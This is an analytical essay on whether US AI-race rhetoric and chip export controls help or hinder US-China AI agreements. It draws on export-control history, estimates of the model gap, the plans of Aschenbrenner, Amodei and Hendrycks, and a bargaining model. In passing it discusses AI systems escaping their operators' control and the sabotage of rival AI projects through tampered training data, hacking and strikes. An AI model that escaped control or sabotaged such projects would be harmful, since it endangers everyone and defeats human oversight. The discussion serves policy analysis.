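# Whether US-Lead Rhetoric and Chip Export Controls Undercut US-China AI Agreements

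## What is in dispute: the agreements, the controls and the US lead

The United States limits the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and many of its politicians describe AI as a race that one of the two countries must win. The two governments are also negotiating over the dangers of AI. On 16 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US Commerce Department filed a rule that requires a licence for data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that week. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed on the principle that humans should always take part in decisions that use military AI.

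Many people who worry about AI risk want the United States to stay ahead of China and support the chip export controls. Critics think these policies prevent agreements with China, while defenders think they make agreements possible. The week of the Shenzhen meeting does not settle the dispute, because critics can argue that the presidents would have agreed on more without the new rule, and defenders can argue that they would have agreed on nothing without years of such rules.

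### The two claims

The critics argue that US leaders use race framing, describing AI development as a contest between countries that one side must win, and back it with chip restrictions. In the critics' account, this leads Chinese officials to conclude that the United States wants to hold China back. The officials then see American AI safety proposals as another way to do so, and refuse agreements they would otherwise have accepted.

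Any link in that chain could be wrong even if the others are right. Officials in Beijing may pay little attention to speeches in Congress. They may distrust the United States mainly because of Taiwan or tariffs, in which case a softer tone on AI would change little. And a government that distrusts a rival can still sign an agreement with it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did repeatedly during the Cold War.

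Defenders of chip export controls argue that the controls keep US developers ahead by reducing the compute, or processing power, that Chinese developers can use to train and run models. They say this lead gives the United States leverage in negotiating an agreement, because a government that is behind and expects to stay behind has a reason to accept limits that would also bind the leader, and the United States has something to offer in return. They also say the controls would help enforce an agreement, because a country that controls the supply of chips can get some idea of where the large stocks are and can cut off a government that breaks its word.

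This chain has weak points too. Smugglers may get round the controls, or Chinese firms may respond by building better chips of their own. The lead may be too short to worry anyone, and it may bring no leverage if US leaders don't intend to trade any of it away. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help to protect "America's lead in the AI race". On that view the controls are permanent, which makes them hard to use in bargaining.

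Moolenaar's statement combines the rhetoric with the controls, as public debate usually does, but they are separate causes. A government could keep every chip rule and stop describing AI as a race, or do the reverse. A lead can also come from sources other than export controls. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure, and pulling ahead depends partly on what democracies themselves build.

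Both chains can operate at once. The same chip rule might make Chinese officials more suspicious and also give them more reason to bargain. The outcome would then depend on which effect is larger, and that may vary with what the two sides are trying to agree on.

### Six kinds of agreement

"An agreement on AI" can mean anything from a meeting to a treaty. The table lists the types roughly from easiest to hardest. Where the United States and China have no example of their own, the example comes from elsewhere or is hypothetical.

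| Kind of agreement | Example | What each government has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The AI dialogue, official US-China talks on AI risks that the two sides agreed to hold in 2026; the White House calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Some political cost at home for sitting down with a rival |
| A warning line | The incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, which the two sides agreed to set up in September 2026 | Admitting an accident to a rival |
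| Parallel declarations | The statements of November 2024 in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | A public position, with no checks on whether anyone keeps to it |
| Exchange of testing practice | The joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the American and British AI safety institutes in 2024 | Showing the other side how one finds dangerous abilities in a model, and perhaps which ones |
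| Verified limits on development | A ceiling on the compute that goes into training any one model, with inspections of data centres | Slower progress, and a rival's inspectors at sensitive sites |
| A binding treaty | A ratified ban on building AI that outperforms people at nearly everything | A legal promise that outlasts the leaders who made it; in the United States, the consent of two thirds of the Senate |

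The order is only approximate. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty without inspections, and a vague AI treaty that also lacked them might be easier to reach than a strict non-treaty limit with inspectors.

A cause that blocks one of these agreements may not affect another. Distrust, the middle step in the critics' argument, is a fairly weak obstacle to a warning line, because a warning that an AI system has escaped its operators' control is useful even when it comes from a distrusted government. It is a much stronger obstacle to inspections, because a government that suspects its rival of trying to hold it back will also suspect the inspectors of spying. The defenders' enforcement argument also applies to some agreements more than others. Control over chips adds nothing to a declaration, but it could matter a great deal once there is a limit that somebody might break.

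Success with an easy agreement is therefore weak evidence about a hard one. The Shenzhen principle is a parallel declaration, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Tighter controls did not prevent this declaration in November 2026, but they could still prevent an agreement on a verified limit.

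### What the chip controls restrict

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which its developers adjust during training through an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Running the finished model takes more arithmetic. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, which perform many operations at once, and link thousands of them together in data centres. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks the industry, Nvidia's H100 chip cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. A frontier project, which aims to build the most capable models of its time, needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

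Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs about half of them by number and accounts for more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design them. Nearly all the designers except Huawei use one manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive component that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch the finest features onto the silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them.

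This concentration makes the controls workable, because a government that can influence a handful of firms can influence the world's supply. US law also lets the Commerce Department restrict many foreign-made chips whose makers rely on American technology. Early measures targeted particular Chinese companies and chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting advanced AI chips as a class, and it widened the rules twice in the next two years.

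- **October 2022.** The bureau required a licence to sell China any chip that passed two thresholds together, one for processing performance and one for the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia's best chips, the A100 and H100, passed both. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips in China, and it barred Americans from helping Chinese plants to make them without a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with a slower connection to other chips.
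- **October 2023.** The bureau dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule. The main measure became "total processing performance": trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. A second measure divides performance by the area of the chip, so that buyers could not get round the rule by combining many small, efficient chips. Licence requirements also spread to dozens of other countries from which chips might travel on to China. Nvidia then designed another compliant chip, the H20, whose sale became a dispute of its own.
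- **December 2024.** The bureau turned to what China needs in order to make AI chips itself. It restricted high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, and it put 140 more companies and other organisations, most of them Chinese, on its list of restricted buyers.

Smugglers still get chips into China despite the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The controls also cut Huawei off from TSMC, but Huawei has its Ascend chips made through a separate chain of suppliers, and they made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

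### How large the US lead is

The US lead is usually given as the number of months since American models reached the level that Chinese models have reached now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It takes a model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind.

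That number depends heavily on when it is measured. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's parameters on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads among models that anyone can download. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. The actual gap between the laboratories could therefore be longer or shorter than the public one.

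Estimates of the gap vary by measure. It looks wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, put the open-weight gap in that field at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. In spring 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, placed DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind.

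At the other extreme, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) because the model beat the newest American ones in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. Yet the same model was 95 days behind on the broad index that Raschka uses when its parameters came out, so a win on one test does not show that the overall gap has closed. The 2026 estimates based on many tests suggest a gap of three to eight months, with the lower end more likely for general ability at the end of the year.

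The US lead in chips is far larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips and attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chips. The report adds that the figures rest mainly on customs records, which may well miss smuggled chips. The figures also show where chips are rather than who uses them, and Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries.

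The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. New capacity has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the total stock has grown at a similar pace, a sevenfold difference is nearly three doublings, or a little over two years, so China now has roughly as much AI compute as the United States had in the second half of 2024. The gap in models is smaller, with China's best matching American ones from three to eight months ago.

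The gaps differ because a model's quality depends on more than compute. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by training more efficiently, learning from what rivals publish, or training on the output of rivals' models. Compute also affects things that test scores don't measure, such as how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how many people or automated agents can use a model after its release. A country could therefore score almost as well as the leader on tests but be able to do much less AI work in a day.

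Chip controls affect the stock of chips before they affect models, because old chips stay useful. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it. Chinese companies could therefore have kept training competitive models on chips bought before October 2022 until well after the controls began. A small gap between US and Chinese models in 2026 does not prove that the controls have failed, and the large gap in chips does not guarantee that the US lead in models will grow.

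## What advocates of a US lead say about a deal with China

The best-known advocates of a US lead want American models to be much further ahead than today's three to eight months. In some of their writing they describe a deal with China, which they usually want the United States to offer only after its lead is secure. Some of their other writing fits the common criticism that they want to win and have no interest in negotiating.

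### A lead without a deal

Jake Sullivan, then Joe Biden's national security adviser, made the official case for a large lead in September 2022, three weeks before the first controls on AI chips as a class. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. He argued that this was no longer enough for technologies on which many others depend, such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in them. He also cited that year's restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could hurt an adversary and even weaken its forces over time.

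Sullivan was talking about a lead in chips, not in AI models. He did not mention negotiations with Beijing or say how large a lead would be enough. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, earlier worries about anyone misusing advanced AI had turned into a focus on China, and US policy came to both support American developers and slow down Chinese ones.

Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the approach in the second half of Biden's term was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. He justified talks by the danger of the rivalry itself. That danger exists whatever the size of the US lead, so this reason for talks does not require waiting.

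Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also left out negotiation in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and Amodei argued that this made export controls more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI, and he feared that China would use more of it for military purposes and pull ahead. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it for a while, and since AI can help build better AI, they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one.

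In a footnote, Amodei adds that he wants to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Other advocates would offer China these benefits in return for something, but Amodei proposes no deal here.

### The lead first, the offer afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the most explicit plan for a deal in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). The plan concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up enormously, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He thinks a country a year or two ahead at that point could have as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it won the ground war in 100 hours. Such a country might even be able to destroy a rival's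 nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

Aschenbrenner calls the chip controls a "huge deal" but does not think they are enough to give the United States the lead. He thinks China could make adequate chips of its own, build power stations faster and steal American algorithms. He therefore calls most urgently for American labs to protect their secrets.

He argues that the lead would first give the United States time for safety. With a two-month lead, it would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of China. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical point, or move much of its compute to research on keeping AI under control. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal in which China accepts safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and the United States promises not to interfere in China's affairs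 and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

He dismisses a safety treaty before that point as "fanciful". He argues that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break the treaty in secret and would expect the other to do the same. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building some more. Cheating on an AI treaty would bring a far greater advantage if a few months of secret work could lead to overwhelming superiority.

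This is a serious argument against limits on development between evenly matched countries. It barely applies to a warning line or to sharing testing practices, because neither country would gain military superiority by breaking those agreements. Aschenbrenner does not discuss them, and nothing in his plan requires the United States to delay them.

Four months later Amodei proposed a similar order of events in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of AI hardware, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its AI to become militarily superior, and it would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other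 countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to give up competing in return for the same benefits, and so avoid a fight with a stronger opponent.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would both wait until late to make the main rival an offer, but their terms differ. Aschenbrenner would promise China noninterference. Amodei hopes that democracies will use their superior AI to get uncensored information into autocracies, and that dissidents there will have AI advisers that their rulers cannot block. He calls the good outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up.

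### What changed in 2026

By January 2026 Amodei expected less from negotiation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he says he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. He says biological weapons may be an exception because even dictatorships do not want terrorists to use them. He does not see how anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop developing such a valuable technology when nobody can enforce the promise.

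He would slow them down instead, by refusing to sell them chips and chipmaking equipment. This would give democracies a few extra years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. He thinks the buffer could not last longer, because China would eventually make its own chips. It has the same purpose as Aschenbrenner's two-year lead, but it requires nothing from Beijing. Democracies would use their own laws to make developers more careful.

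Four months later, Amodei's company, Anthropic, was more positive about talks. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls could help secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It also wants to stop Chinese developers from training their models on the output of American ones. It calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states, and says that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. It supports dialogue with Chinese AI experts in the meantime.

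Anthropic does not say what the favourable terms would be or what the United States would offer in return. It supports wanting a lead by explaining how a close race could push companies to release models too early and governments to put off regulation. But it gives no example to support its separate claim that a large lead would make Beijing more cooperative. That claim needs independent support because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it recommends.

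In June, Amodei returned to the idea of the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. "Less naturally aligned" countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He writes that ideally the whole world would join, which in principle includes China, but he makes no separate offer to Beijing.

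| Text | What produces the lead | When China gets an offer | What China would get | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Secure laboratories, data centres in the United States, chip controls | Once the US is clearly going to win | Noninterference and a share of the benefits | Not stated, but the US would enforce safety norms from its lead |
| Amodei, October 2024 | A joint supply chain, fast building, chip controls | After much of the world has joined the coalition | The benefits of AI, and no war with a stronger coalition | Isolation |
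| Amodei, January 2026 | Chip controls | No general offer; perhaps talks on bioweapons | Not stated | The controls stay either way |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Tighter controls, no copying of US models, faster adoption of AI | Expert dialogue now; better prospects with a large lead | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Sharing chips inside the coalition and denying them outside | Whenever it meets the coalition's standards | Chips, shared benefits and mutual defence | No chips, and containment |

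Only Aschenbrenner specifies when to make the offer and what each side would give. It is therefore wrong to treat all these authors as opposed to any deal, but critics who say the advocates have thought little about one have a good case.

### Why China might not wait

All the plans that delay the offer assume that China will let the United States reach the point of making it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that it would not. The three are an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a company that supplies AI training data. They share Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence could give one country dominance over the rest, but they conclude that a country that falls behind will try to stop the leader's project while it still can. It would fear that the leader might succeed and dominate it, or might lose control of an AI system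 that then endangers everyone.

China would have many ways to try to sabotage a US AI project. Spies could find out how the project works, and insiders could tamper with the training data. Hackers could make chips fail or attack the power supply. Missiles would be the last resort, and large data centres above ground are hard to defend against them. The United States could do the same to China. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the relationship between the AI powers.

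Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives on all sides to disable a rival's computers before it pulls away, and he gives the risk of last-ditch Chinese sabotage as one reason to make China an offer. But he would make the offer at the end of that dangerous period, and if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, the attacks would begin well before then.

Their plan instead bases negotiation on both sides being vulnerable to sabotage, and neither has to be ahead. A government can demand inspections if it can credibly threaten sabotage, and has a reason to allow them if it fears sabotage itself. They suggest that AI systems could one day carry out the inspections, checking the code in a data centre and reporting only whether it breaks the rules, so that no human inspector learns any secrets.

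They nevertheless support chip controls, and want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with licences, inventories and inspections. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and hope China would guard its own chips the same way. Yet their example of smuggling is a shipment diverted from Singapore to China, and they reject the view that American companies should sell chips to anyone who can pay. This position is in tension with their claim that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". By their own reasoning, controls strict enough to create such a disadvantage would give China a motive for sabotage, though controls that mainly track chips would not.

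*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favours both deterrence and cooperation over a race, warns that deterrence risks military escalation. It adds that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. The paper expects deterrence to slow AI progress only temporarily.

Other critics object to describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that this description is risky even if no race is under way, because it can encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the belief that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and warns that acting on that belief could start such a race. Aschenbrenner's own text is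 compatible with this objection, since he did not claim that China was making an all-out effort in 2024. He writes about what China will do "if and when" its leaders recognize the technology's importance, and recommends planning for an all-out effort.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply more directly in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that governments understand this. Those assumptions, they argue, are also reasons not to race, because a race would then carry a high risk of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to democracy at home. They think both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race as long as each trusted the other to hold back. Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to cheat would be too strong. Much of this disagreement depends on what a country could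 expect to gain by cheating. Cheating is attractive if it leads to dominance, but much less so if a rushed project would probably end with nobody in control, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the likely result of a full-speed intelligence explosion.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences. His objection addresses the advocates' main reason for wanting a lead, which is national security.

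### An offer or a demand to surrender

If the plan works and China has not attacked, an American president could then make Aschenbrenner's offer. China's leaders could treat it as a real choice only if they could survive refusing it. By Aschenbrenner's account, they could not be sure of that. He thinks the United States would by then be able to destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties of its own, and he writes that China's "only option is to come to the table". This is closer to a negotiated surrender than to an ordinary bargain, even if the terms are generous, because victors have sometimes offered generous terms too.

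Generous terms are also worth less when nobody can enforce them. The United States would promise not to interfere in China, and every later president would have to keep that promise. If the American lead had become permanent, China would have no way to punish a breach. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides might prefer the deal but one cannot credibly promise to keep it. Chinese leaders could doubt the promise even if they believed the president making it. Current Affairs, an American magazine, criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points to recent American uses of force abroad. Officials in Beijing could cite the same uses of force as a reason to doubt any guarantee of noninterference.

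The offer would be more genuine if the US lead were less complete. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to think that nuclear deterrence could survive even superintelligence. Governments can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably miss dozens of warheads. If deterrence survived, China could refuse the deal without inviting conquest, and could threaten serious harm if the United States later broke its word on something vital. Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would still protect a country this way, but he does not rule it out.

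The plan works best in this middle range, where China is too far behind to win the race but still strong enough to protect itself. The United States would have time to be careful, and China would have a reason to accept a deal but could still refuse one. Reaching that range and staying in it is difficult. Aschenbrenner's argument about cheating applies if the lead is too short, and his guarantee depends on American goodwill alone if it is too long. A lead of 12 to 24 months, Anthropic's figure, might be about right if progress is slow but overwhelming during an intelligence explosion. Amodei compares a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

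The terms also matter, because China's leaders would give up much less in a deal that left the Communist Party in power than in one that threatened their rule. Aschenbrenner proposes noninterference, which is designed to leave them in power. Amodei's position is harder for officials in Beijing to interpret. In his June essay, he promises coalition members full authority over their own affairs but requires them to give up AI-powered repression, and he regards China's existing surveillance as an example of that. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". An official who read both essays could reasonably conclude that membership required political change.

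As evidence that his kind of deal can work, Aschenbrenner cites the US offer of help with civilian nuclear power in return for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty applied this bargain to countries without nuclear weapons and allowed the Soviet Union and China to keep theirs. In a closer parallel, China would keep a powerful AI industry and work with the United States to stop others from building dangerous systems. That resembles the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues more than Aschenbrenner's.

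China might well accept a late offer if it had no better option. The larger problem is that the plan could give China reasons to build its own chips, steal American algorithms and prepare for sabotage before any offer is made. Its leaders can read these essays now, and they may expect weak guarantees once the United States is far ahead.

China also has a reason to seek a deal early, before its position gets worse. This is the best reply that defenders of a US lead can make, but it works only if the United States is willing to bargain early too. Aschenbrenner would make no offer until victory is clear, so his plan puts pressure on China without letting it respond by negotiating. Sullivan's diplomacy and Anthropic's support for dialogue do not have this defect. Bessent has claimed that the current US lead, which is much shorter than two years, made the 2026 talks possible.

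## How a lead, shared danger and distrust change the room for a deal

Bessent says the US lead brought China to negotiate, while critics say the pursuit of that lead keeps China from negotiating. Both claims concern the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. A small model with invented numbers illustrates where the claims conflict.

The model simplifies an idea from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments fight when both lose something by fighting. Suppose two players must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting. Because fighting costs both players money, a range of such splits exists whichever player is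 stronger. Fearon concluded that an explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from finding such a deal or keeping it.

### What a lead moves and what it leaves alone

In an AI race, a shared danger takes the place of the costs of war. Suppose the United States and China compete for a prize worth 1, and the winner takes all of it. The United States wins with probability p. With probability c, the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, for example because people lose control of an AI system. A deal that restrains both countries lowers that probability to d and gives the United States a share s of the benefits. Each country accepts if the deal is worth at least as much to it as racing:

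- The United States accepts if s(1 − d) ≥ p(1 − c).
- China accepts if (1 − s)(1 − d) ≥ (1 − p)(1 − c).

Let p = 0.7, c = 0.2 and d = 0.05. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the United States and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to China. The deal leaves 0.95 to divide, so the United States needs a share of at least 0.56/0.95, or about 0.59, and China needs at least 0.24/0.95, or about 0.25. Both gain from any deal that gives the United States a share between 0.59 and 0.75.

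In an even race (p = 0.5), the range runs from 0.42 to 0.58. Its width is about 0.16 in both cases because the formula for the width, (c − d)/(1 − d), does not contain p. A lead therefore improves the leader's terms without changing the room for a deal, which comes from the danger that the deal would remove.

Evenly matched countries have as much to bargain over as a leader and a follower, so a deal doesn't require a US lead. A lead doesn't prevent a deal either, but it does rule out some treaties. Once p passes about 0.59, the United States does better by racing than by accepting an equal split. A confident American government would then refuse equal limits, which Chinese officials might regard as the only fair ones.

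A lead can still affect the room for a deal indirectly, by changing c, the danger of a race. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long lead so that it can stop and work on safety. If that cut the danger from 0.2 to 0.1, the room would shrink to about 0.05. Both countries would be safer, but an agreement would be less valuable to them because it would have less danger left to remove. If the follower instead resorted to sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, the danger would rise and the room would grow.

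The range of acceptable deals also depends on how much the winner gains. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, could dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Like IAPS, he thinks nuclear deterrence could survive, and he adds that a rival facing better missile defences could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities. If the winner therefore takes 0.7 of the benefits and the loser keeps 0.3, the range at p = 0.7 runs from 0.49 to 0.65. Its width is still 0.16, but an equal split is acceptable again.

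Exaggerating the value of winning therefore makes an equal treaty harder to reach, even if the lead stays the same. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, advises a leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He adds that the US government has little control over this because companies seeking investors have strong reasons to oversell it.

### How much distrust a deal can survive

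If China thinks the United States will break the deal with probability h, and that this would leave China with nothing, China's condition becomes (1 − h)(1 − s)(1 − d) ≥ (1 − p)(1 − c). With p = 0.7 and h = 0.2, China needs a share of 0.32 instead of 0.25. Moderate distrust reduces the US advantage without preventing a deal. Once h passes about 0.38, China needs more than the United States will give, so no split is acceptable to both.

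In an even race the range closes earlier, when h reaches about 0.27, because a follower with a poor chance of winning has less to lose by trusting the leader. This helps the defenders' case, since a lead that raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 keeps a deal possible with up to 11 more percentage points of Chinese distrust. Critics reply that the policies behind the lead also create distrust. In this model, they are right about the net effect if race framing and chip controls together add more than 11 points to h.

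The United States can also distrust China. If it sees a 10% chance that China will cheat and leave it with nothing, China's limit drops from 0.38 to about 0.27. If the two countries distrust each other equally, the range closes at about 0.16, regardless of the size of the lead.

Such distrust can grow even between governments that only want to be safe. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced the problem to the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. Cooperation that would benefit everyone if others returned it may bring disaster if they do not. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* quotes Jervis's definition, that the dilemma exists when many of the means by which a state tries to become more secure "decrease the security of others". Jervis thought the dilemma would be milder where defence has the advantage over attack, and where states can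 tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to draw for an AI data centre, because the same chips can serve a hospital or an army.

Jervis also contrasted two accounts of how hostility grows. In the spiral model, each side mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds with precautions of its own. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and sees concessions as weakness. If the spiral model fits the US-China relationship, chip controls needlessly add to Chinese distrust. If the deterrence model fits, lifting the controls would strengthen a government that intends to exploit the concession. Critics of race framing mostly assume a spiral, while Moolenaar's phrase "our foremost enemy" fits the deterrence model.

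Fearon showed that the kind of commitment problem Aschenbrenner's late offer would face can arise even between governments that understand each other's motives perfectly. In the model, h could therefore combine doubts about American intentions with the expectation that any American government would eventually have an incentive to cheat. A friendlier tone might reduce the doubts, but it would not change the incentive.

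Talk may not be enough even to remove doubts about intentions, because a government that planned to cheat would also sound friendly. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that costly signals can do better if trustworthy governments are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. A trustworthy government can then make a gesture that a cheat would find too risky to copy.

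A gesture that makes a deal possible can still leave the United States worse off. Suppose China's distrust is high enough to prevent a deal, and the United States makes a gesture that lowers its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.65. The United States would benefit only if the gesture brought h below about 0.28. If h fell only to 0.30, a deal would become possible, but the United States would have done better to keep its full lead and race.

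Laboratory experiments by Yoder and Haynes (2020) supported Kydd's theory. That makes reassurance plausible between well-meaning rivals, though the participants didn't have years of hostile statements to overcome. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments will believe actions over words when the two conflict. He also expects restraint to improve a bad reputation less than its advocates hope.

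### When the two sides judge the race differently

So far both countries have known the true odds. The table shows what happens when one of them misjudges the race. The true values are p = 0.7, c = 0.2 and d = 0.05, and neither country fears cheating.

| Mistaken belief | Smallest share the US accepts | Largest US share China accepts | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| China thinks a race is no more dangerous than a deal | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
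| The US thinks a race is no more dangerous than a deal | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| China thinks it has an even chance of winning | 0.59 | 0.58 | None |

A deal can still be possible when the follower underrates the danger. Even if China saw no extra danger in racing, it would still accept a deal, because the United States does see the danger and would make concessions to avoid it. But less distrust would then be enough to rule out a deal, with the threshold falling from 0.38 to 0.27. When the United States leads, American complacency about AI risk is a greater obstacle than Chinese complacency, because the leader has more to gain from racing.

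The Chinese and American governments may also understate the danger as a tactic, because each would get better terms if it convinced the other that it was not worried. Fearon considers this incentive to mislead one of the two main reasons why rational states miss deals that would benefit both. Both governments have this incentive, so their public statements are weak evidence of how much their leaders fear AI.

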